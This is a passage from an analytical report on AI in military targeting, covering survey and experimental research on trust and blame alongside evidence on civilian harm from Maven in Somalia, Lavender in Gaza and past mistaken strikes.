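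The model forecast more accurately than the humans in every study. The humans' average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. People who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 percent of them had seen it beat the human. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

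Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.49. This difference of about 0.7 standard deviations is large for a psychology experiment. People's confidence in their own forecasts fell from 2.70 to 2.47 after they had seen their own mistakes, but the change was not statistically significant.

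The effects on confidence and on choices both varied considerably between the studies. When the published test results for choices are converted into correlations, the correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model is 0.38 in the first student study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies, where the model made about half as much error as the humans. A large enough advantage in accuracy might therefore overcome the aversion, as Dietvorst and colleagues accept. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the airline studies also used different participants and a different payment rule.

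It can be reasonable to lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. Suppose an officer thinks a new system is equally likely to err once in 1,000 decisions or once in 20. After a single error, the worse rate is fifty times as likely as the better one, and the officer should raise the expected error rate from about 2.6 to 4.9 percent. If the officer already expected a human analyst to err one time in ten, the same mistake by the analyst is no surprise. But at 4.9 percent, the machine would still err about half as often as the analyst, so an officer who goes back to the analyst has overreacted. Among Dietvorst's participants who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human.

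High expectations can also do harm before the first error. In the groups that had seen no forecasts, people were correctly more confident in the model than in the human. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' robot experiments were similarly confident in a machine that guessed at random, and they never found out when it was wrong. Someone who expects a machine to be almost perfect has little reason to check its work and a strong reason to stop using it once it fails. An analyst might approve a system's targets for months without looking closely, until it marks a clinic as a command post. Headquarters might then switch the system off and return to a slower method that makes more mistakes.

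None of these experiments followed the same people from excessive trust to excessive distrust, so this sequence is an inference from separate results. If the inference is right, forces should tell users a system's measured error rate before they start using it. An analyst who expects one flag in twenty to be wrong has reason to check for errors and less reason to be shocked when one turns up.

### Does better accuracy win the public over?

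In a 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55 percent of Americans surveyed opposed fully autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban cite such opposition because the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

Horowitz then tested whether the opposition depends on what people know about the weapons. In a survey of Americans published in 2016, 48 percent of respondents given no context opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them. Support was higher among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were more effective than the alternatives.

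Carpenter objected to this design in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The survey told people about the possible advantages of autonomous weapons but never that they might malfunction or kill civilians. Carpenter considered it biased and thought it measured when people would set aside their moral concerns. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. Horowitz left out a version in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed them, and the open question was whether anything would change their minds.

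An unprompted answer shows what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, and Horowitz's experiment shows that persuasion can work. The experiment does not show whether accuracy removes the preference for human control, because a weapon can be more effective at destroying enemy forces without being safer for civilians.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, directly tested the effect of accuracy on people's preferences. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. The force suspects a village contains a training camp. Its commander can send a drone whose human pilot chooses the targets or one whose computer program chooses them. Participants said which drone they preferred. Some first read how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents, based on previous operations.

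Without any information on risk, 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when the risks were equal, and rose another tenfold when the human-piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians. If these odds ratios are unadjusted, about 13 percent chose the autonomous drone at equal risk and about 61 percent when it was modestly safer. A much larger safety advantage raised the share only to about 66 percent, and that increase was not statistically significant.

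Greater accuracy removed most people's preference for human control. When the risk to civilians was equal, nearly nine in ten chose the human pilot, and about a third still did when the machine was much less likely to kill civilians. The typical respondent seems to have wanted the machine to be somewhat better than a person rather than near-perfect.

These participants had read risk figures, whereas Dietvorst's had watched a forecaster make mistakes. Someone may accept a drone that misidentifies fewer civilians than a pilot does, then turn against it after seeing photographs of a family it has killed. *Algorithmic Aversion?* does not test this, because nobody in its scenario had died yet. It also presented the risk figures as established facts. Armed forces seldom have such figures, so in practice the public would have to rely on claims by a ministry or a manufacturer.

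Beliefs about accuracy explain part of the initial aversion. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people put the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks roughly equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone. Some participants in the main experiment wrote that only humans should kill humans, or that a person can feel compassion and hold fire.

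Such views fit Bigman and Gray's finding, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, that people dislike leaving moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war to machines, partly because machines lack a complete mind. They fit less well with a common philosophical objection based on human dignity. In another survey for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, with 1,037 Americans, 41 percent said being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot, but 71 percent saw no difference in human dignity.

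Later work supports the main result. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found in two national surveys that moral conviction was common, but that some people's attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran the risk experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

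Participants in these experiments either chose between two drones or rated one weapon. Their answers do not show how many civilian deaths they would accept, because someone who picks the safer drone may think that nobody should bomb the village at all.

### Officers and cadets

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, each officer read nine accounts of an invented AI system in a war against a major power and rated how much they would trust it. The accounts varied at random in nine features, including how the military used the system, how precise it was and who oversaw it.

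Officers trusted a system more if it was precise, supervised by a human and non-lethal. They also trusted it more if it reduced civilian casualties, protected their own troops, contributed to the mission and operated under international oversight. Their trust fell sharply when a system carried out strikes on its own.

Precision therefore mattered to officers, but the summary does not show that it removed their preference for human control, because it gives only the average effect of each feature separately. Finding out whether accuracy can replace supervision would require comparing trust ratings for very precise autonomous weapons with those for less precise supervised ones. The sample is also small and not representative. Lushenko counts more than 800 observations, but nine ratings from one officer provide less information than ratings from nine different officers.

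One respondent wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from any strike system without a human to hold accountable. How strict that standard is depends on what the 95 percent measures. If 95 percent of the people a system attacks must be combatants, the standard allows about one civilian death for every 19 combatants killed. If the system must instead classify 95 percent of civilians correctly, the ratio of civilians to combatants killed could be far higher, as in the earlier worked example. An officer who sets an accuracy requirement needs to specify which measure applies.

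Another respondent would accept civilian casualties from a system if it saved at least as many American soldiers. Two officers can agree that accuracy matters and still tolerate very different numbers of civilian deaths.

Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI systems more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission.

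This does not necessarily conflict with the West Point experiment, in which cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. That experiment observed how cadets used advice, while Lushenko asked cadets how they felt about whole systems and compared them with older officers. A cadet can be willing to serve beside an imperfect machine and still check its recommendations.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, analyses the war-college experiment for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. The results are similar: officers trusted AI more when it was precise, partly under human control and not used for lethal purposes. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The survey is weak evidence against that claim, because people who say their trust depends on precision may still fail to notice an imprecise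 recommendation when they are tired. It does show what senior officers think they should require of AI.

### Support in nine countries

Many surveys cover only "killer robots", although armed forces use AI for much else. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland.

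Three of the uses were not lethal: analysing satellite images for supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, average support was higher for the non-lethal uses than for the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, it was highest for identifying targets, lower for suggesting attacks during combat and lowest for the fully autonomous system. Removing the human reduced support more when the AI could kill than when it could not.

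Even so, the fully autonomous system averaged below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it scored 3.89. By contrast, an older Ipsos poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use*, found that 61 percent of 18,795 respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 percent supported it. In China, 60 percent were opposed.

Opinion may have softened since then, but the two questions differ too much to show this. The 2026 survey described a defensive system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield and did not mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have provoked more principled opposition. Their study measures which jobs people would give to AI, but it gave no error rates, so it can't show how many mistakes they would tolerate.

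People's general view of AI was the best predictor of their support. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 points for each point of greater acceptance of military force. Opposition in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but it clearly predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system.

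People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Some may fear AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it for the same reason. A survey taken at one point in time cannot test that explanation.

Of the three lethal uses, people were most comfortable with AI that finds targets for a person to approve. This ranking matters for decision support, but the one-sentence description was too short to explain how closely that person would check the targets.

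### Whom people blame

Philosophers who oppose autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could answer for the deaths. Most Americans seem to see this problem but not to give it much weight. *Algorithmic Aversion?* surveyed 1,037 people and found that 57 percent thought it harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths when the drone was autonomous, and 55 percent thought the same of moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

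In the main experiment, one group was told that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for an unlawful killing of civilians. This made no significant difference to their choice, and few participants mentioned responsibility when they explained it. They may have assumed that someone would answer for the strike anyway, or one sentence may not have been enough to reassure them. Either way, a government should not expect to win support for such weapons just by promising to hold officers accountable.

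Other experiments measure blame after a decision. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz describe a missile strike that would destroy a terrorist compound but may kill a child. Calling off the strike protects the child but risks a terrorist attack. The decision-maker is a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. More than 80 percent of the participants included in the comparison thought the strike should go ahead, whichever of the three was deciding.

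People blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but did not make the same distinction for the machines. Malle and colleagues explain this by the pilot's place in a chain of command. Superiors had approved the strike, so a pilot who cancelled it was going against them, whereas people less readily see a machine as part of such a structure.

Only 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and only 51 percent about the drone. The comparison leaves out the rest, so the results describe people who think it makes sense to judge a machine.

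A much larger follow-up found a difference in the opposite direction. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2025), in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, report 13 studies with 7,670 participants on the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save several. People again had similar views of what humans and robots should do. But they blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to make the sacrifice, possibly because they sympathised with a human who faced an impossible choice. In these experiments, whether people blamed machines more or less than humans depended on what the decision-maker did and what excuses were available in the story.

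Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany who was responsible in Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Participants were quite willing to hold the aircraft itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it. This is a problem for a military that expects the public to hold its commanders responsible rather than the machine.

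In another experiment, people judged the machine more leniently. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine kills a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine had made an error, people put more blame on the one that erred. When both had erred, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

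The two results are compatible because Sparrow's aircraft chose to commit the crime for reasons of its own, while Awad's drivers had failed to correct a car's mistake. An officer who approves a wrong recommendation resembles the driver. If people judge targeting as they judge driving, they will focus on the officer who failed to catch the error and give too little attention to the software that made it, creating a moral crumple zone. With an autonomous weapon and no obvious human error, they may instead blame the machine and partly excuse its commanders. A driver can see the road but an officer may see only a score, so nobody knows how well the car results apply to targeting.

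Such experiments help to predict how the public and the press will react to a mistaken strike, but they cannot establish who is responsible for it. A machine does not become able to answer for a death because many people blame it, nor does an officer who had no chance to check a target become guilty. The stories given to participants also state what everyone knew and did, which is often disputed after a real strike.

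### Whether operators feel responsible

People who act with a machine may also judge their own part differently. Psychologists call the feeling that one's own action caused something the sense of agency. They can ask people how responsible they feel, or measure it indirectly. People who press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards usually judge the delay to be shorter if they pressed voluntarily than if something moved their finger. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, though it does not measure moral responsibility.

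*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue, 2025) used both survey and experimental methods with military cadets who played drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be nearby. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. In the morally difficult cases, their decisions shifted towards the AI's advice.

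The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, even when it had urged restraint and although they still made the decisions themselves. The indirect measure did not show the same decline, and it rose in the morally difficult cases, which may mean that the cadets felt more strongly there that the action was their own. The study therefore does not show that AI simply weakens people's sense that they are the authors of their decisions.

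That would matter most if people who feel less responsible also check less carefully, which the study did not test. Feeling less responsible does not change what anyone owes the victims. An officer's guilt or detachment may not reflect whether they had a chance to reject the target.

Obeying a person can have a similar effect. Caspar and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, let military participants give another person painful electric shocks for money, either by free choice or on the experimenter's orders. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to reduce the sense of agency even when people chose freely, but trained officers had a stronger sense of agency than junior participants. The study compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether officer training strengthened the sense of agency or people who already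 had a strong one were more likely to become officers. If training is the cause, armies could try to teach officers to regard a decision as their own when a machine has recommended it.

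## Civilian harm and accuracy figures from fielded systems

Nobody died in those experiments, but armed forces have used drones, and later targeting software, in war for long enough to leave records that might show whether better equipment protects civilians.

A fair test would compare strikes that used the technology with similar strikes that did not, against the same enemy and in the same kind of place. Both groups would need to follow the same rules about whom to attack and how many bystanders to put at risk, because a commander who relaxes those rules will kill more civilians whatever the equipment. Someone with no stake in the result would then need to establish who died. Ideally, the force would randomly choose which of its targeting teams got the software.

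The test would also need many strikes. If civilians are harmed in 20 percent of strikes without the software and 10 percent with it, the test needs about 200 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It should report total harm as well as harm per strike, because forces may use better software to attack more often. No armed force is known to have run such a test.

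### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Figures from drone strikes offer indirect evidence about newer targeting systems. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses who advised the American military, examined classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He reported in *Drone Strikes* (2013) that a drone attack was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as an attack by a crewed aircraft. One might have expected drone crews to make fewer mistakes than fighter pilots, because they can watch a house for hours from safety.

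Jets and drones were used against the same enemy in the same year, which rules out many other explanations. But their missions may have differed. If jets were mostly used to bomb hillsides from which insurgents were shooting at troops, while drones were mostly used to target individuals in villages, the drones would have harmed more civilians regardless of who flew them. Outsiders cannot check this because the records are secret. Lewis and a co-author, Sarah Holewinski, pointed to training and thought drone crews needed more instruction in avoiding civilian casualties.

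Even so, a tenfold difference suggests that watching for longer is not enough to protect civilians. This fits Heuer's account of analysts, since extra video may not correct a crew's mistaken first impression.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to have AI search the drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a map-based display built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target in live video. The user selects one, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Language models can now answer questions about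 the data and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, spent several years investigating the programme for her book *Project Maven* (2026). She said in an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the developers had counted six points at which a human took part in the decision cycle. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing the human at three of these points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at another. A person still made the final decision to strike.

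The most quoted figure about the system is how many staff it saves. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. This is an impressive saving in labour, but the exercises had no real civilians to misidentify, and the comparison does not include either group's error rate. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures only for the speed.

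A smaller staff also has less time for each target, unless it attacks fewer of them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the intelligence agency that develops Maven's image recognition, put the system's capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision. No one has shown that a real cell works at this pace, but one officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

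### How accurate its detections are

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven could do so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. The Kyiv Independent repeated these figures, and people still cite them, but they describe software that is now more than two years old.

Manson's book adds many more, though most of them are also about past versions. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book by Kraus (2026), reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in Somalia, where it was first used in the field in late 2017. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked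 in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust.

The same thing happened in Ukraine in 2022, when models trained elsewhere were used on images containing snow and tanks with their turrets blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, Manson told The Wire China, and recovered only after the Americans had collected new images and retrained the software. A force that relies on such a system in a new place may therefore have its worst error rates in the first days of a war, when it is likely to be attacking fastest. At sea, the software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but its accuracy is still unsatisfactory, and a drop of spray on the lens can make it lose track of a ship.

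CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024. This is plausible given the general progress of AI, but CSIS gives no newer error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement is.

The 60 percent figure for tanks looks like a hit rate, which leaves out false positives. *Point, click, destroy* gives a more useful count, reporting that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, people would have to remove 1,000 false detections over 100 square kilometres.

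Most of these figures also measure how well systems find objects, which is only part of deciding whether someone is a lawful target. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that developers had wanted an early algorithm to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft found such distinctions too hard to teach it and settled for two categories, people and vehicles. An algorithm could correctly label every human in a video as a "person" without helping anyone apply the rule of distinction between civilians and combatants. Experienced human screeners could often tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, though the difference might be only three pixels.

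Maven's developers also found it hard to say whether their algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for human accuracy. Bo described this shortage of statistics, and the 84 percent figure for tanks is a rare exception.

Individual cases show that the software can detect things people miss. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. The comparison was fair in one respect, since both had the same footage, but it was a single case chosen after the event, and it does not show how often Maven would miss people.

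Better detection can also lead to deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a man who was in the vehicle, says he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The attack killed his friends, and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the inference about who was inside was wrong.

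### Somalia before and after Maven

The best attempt to connect Maven with civilian deaths is an analysis of Somalia that Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026. Its author, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used Manson's finding that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase with American special forces, in December 2017. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes in the country, so Shabibi could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the last row of this table follows:

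| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for about 19.

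The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. If the fractions represent about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a gap this large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. With so few strikes, the analysis could also easily have missed a real improvement.

Airwars builds its counts from local news, social media, photographs and the work of other investigators. It rates a claim of civilian harm as "fair" if it finds two or more credible sources (The Intercept, 2020). In its 2020 review, Airwars estimated that American actions in Somalia had killed between 71 and 139 civilians since 2007, while US Africa Command had admitted to two. A later Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, puts the toll at 91 to 167, while American forces accept five.

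There are good reasons to prefer the Airwars figures. In August 2018 the command announced that a strike had killed four terrorists and no civilians. Its internal assessment, which The Intercept obtained, described only two of the four men as armed and linked only three of them to the armed group al-Shabaab. Amnesty International interviewed seven people and concluded that three of the dead, a businessman and two well-diggers, were civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa until June 2017, said that the military treated any man of fighting age as a legitimate target if he was seen with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area it considered supportive of the group. The command disputes this. If Bolduc is right, the official count leaves out many of the errors.

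Airwars can make mistakes too, especially where al-Shabaab influences what local people report. A constant bias would matter little here because it would affect both periods, but a change in reporting would matter more. If researchers and journalists paid closer attention to Somalia as the bombing increased, they would have found a larger share of the deaths in the second period than in the first.

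The greatest difficulty is that the rules changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that it would not harm civilians. The new rules allowed offensive strikes on anyone the command considered a member of al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and fewer attacks needed vetting by agencies in Washington, according to The Nation. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. Bolduc said the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically".

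Relaxed rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, and Airwars found both. The increase had also begun before the software arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in an article preserved in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than three times as many as the year before. Maven reached Baledogle near the end of that year. A strike on 12 November 2017 killed three men who had gone to irrigate their fields. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions for such incidents.

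The comparison is hard to interpret because Shabibi's first period includes about fifteen months under the old rules and nine under the new, looser ones, which applied throughout the period after Maven arrived. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would be better, but it would leave even fewer strikes, and other things were also changing, such as the use of private contractors.

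It is also unclear how much the Americans in Somalia used Maven. The early algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and Manson told Hendrix that the analysts "very quickly stopped using it". Kraus writes that the operators disconnected the software and returned to it later, with help from a contractor. So for an unknown part of the second period, strikes that Airwars counts as coming after Maven did not involve it. This weakens both the case that Maven caused the extra deaths and any claim that it was tried in Somalia and failed to protect civilians.

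Shabibi is therefore correct that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The headline of the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), could lead readers to conclude that AI caused the rise, although the article acknowledges the other causes. Palantir told the two organisations that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali record does not support that claim either.

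Repeating the analysis for recent years will be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 but stopped publishing its casualty estimates in 2025.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has used two AI systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender identifies people. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *Lavender*, an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers.

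According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it had marked 37,000 people. Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent were correct. The army then approved the system for wide use. One officer, also quoted by Airwars, described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers mainly used the time to check that the target was a man.

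At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. But the check could only compare Lavender's classifications with other intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes. It also tested only whether someone was connected with Hamas, and not everyone connected with Hamas is a lawful target.

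The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, software organised the information and a human approved the result. The accounts differ on how much work the human did, and the Israeli military could help settle this by publishing how long its officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

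Lavender's output also depended on human choices. One of Abraham's sources said the number of names rose and fell with the definition of a Hamas operative. When officers used a broad definition, the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Officers also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. The sources said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks of the war.

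The New York Times supported this last point in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (December 2024), which reported that an order on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and could sometimes risk up to five. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

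The limit on bystander deaths could matter more than the accuracy of the software. Suppose officers order ten strikes on people whom Lavender has marked as junior militants, and each strike kills 20 bystanders, the most allowed. With a 10 percent error rate, one of the ten targets is the wrong man, so 201 people die who were not militants. A perfect version of Lavender would prevent the one mistaken strike and save 21 of them. Keeping the faulty version and lowering the limit to five would save 150. The real numbers were different because 20 was the maximum and not the average, but the software's error rate would matter more than the limit only if the limit were close to zero.

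The war in Gaza does not show whether AI makes targeting better or worse. The army adopted Lavender widely in the same weeks as it loosened its rules, no comparable group of strikes took place without such systems, and the two sides dispute how many of the dead were fighters. The available evidence does suggest that accurate software would not have protected civilians from the harm that commanders' limits allowed.

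### Strikes with no record of the software

These comparisons would be easier if armed forces recorded which strikes used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find the targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing nearby. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and the US Air Force chief of staff sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

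When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If the command cannot tell whether software helped to select a target, the lack of any indication means very little. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

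Without such records, nobody can reliably separate strikes that used AI from those that didn't, and guessing hides real differences. Suppose that half of all strikes use the software, and that civilians are harmed in 10 percent of these and 20 percent of the others. If researchers put three in ten strikes of each kind in the wrong group, they will find rates of 13 and 17 percent, and the software's benefit will appear to be four percentage points instead of ten. If they sort the strikes at random, the benefit will disappear. Guessing would hide evidence of harm in the same way, so a force that keeps no records cannot show whether its software protects civilians or endangers them.

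The missing information also makes particular deaths harder to investigate, as when the Pentagon examined whether Maven played a part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

The obstacle does not seem to be technical. People who work with the Maven Smart System told Manson that it tags every piece of data, so investigators could trace each one through the system. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence reports. A strike file could include such labels. But recording only whether AI was used would not be enough, because spotting a truck six hours before an attack is different from recommending that it be bombed. A useful record would state what the software flagged and with what score, what other evidence the analyst consulted, and how long the review took. It would also have to include the recommendations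 that people rejected, because files on the strikes that went ahead may not show whether a reviewer approves everything or catches most errors.

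## Official investigations of mistaken strikes, 1988 to 2021

When a mistaken strike causes a scandal, the force responsible usually investigates it. Investigators can recover details that routine strike files leave out, such as what a screen showed at a given second and what the operator said about it. American forces made all four mistakes examined here. A warship shot down an airliner in 1988, a missile battery shot down a British jet in 2003, a gunship attacked a hospital in 2015, and a drone killed an aid worker and nine other people in 2021.

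The same questions apply to each case: what the sensors showed, what people believed, where the error arose, whether better equipment would have prevented it, and whom the military punished. None of these strikes is known to have involved modern AI, so they also provide a baseline for how often anyone was punished for mistaken strikes made without it.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by the Iranian military and airlines. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, linked a long-range radar to computers that tracked many aircraft at once. It recorded its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare what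 the system had measured with what the crew remembered. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them.

The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily from take-off. When the ship fired, the airliner was ten nautical miles away at about 12,950 feet, flying at 385 knots. But his crew had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship and gaining speed.

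The crew's belief that Flight 655 was an F-14 came partly from the equipment. A transponder is a radio that answers queries with a code, and only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Flight 655 never did. But about three minutes after it took off, an operator who had selected it on his console saw a Mode II code that Iranian F-14s had used. Fogarty concluded that the console was still set to receive replies from the area around the airfield, because the reception range did not follow a selected aircraft and the operator had to move it by hand. The atmospheric conditions that day could have let a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas reach the ship.

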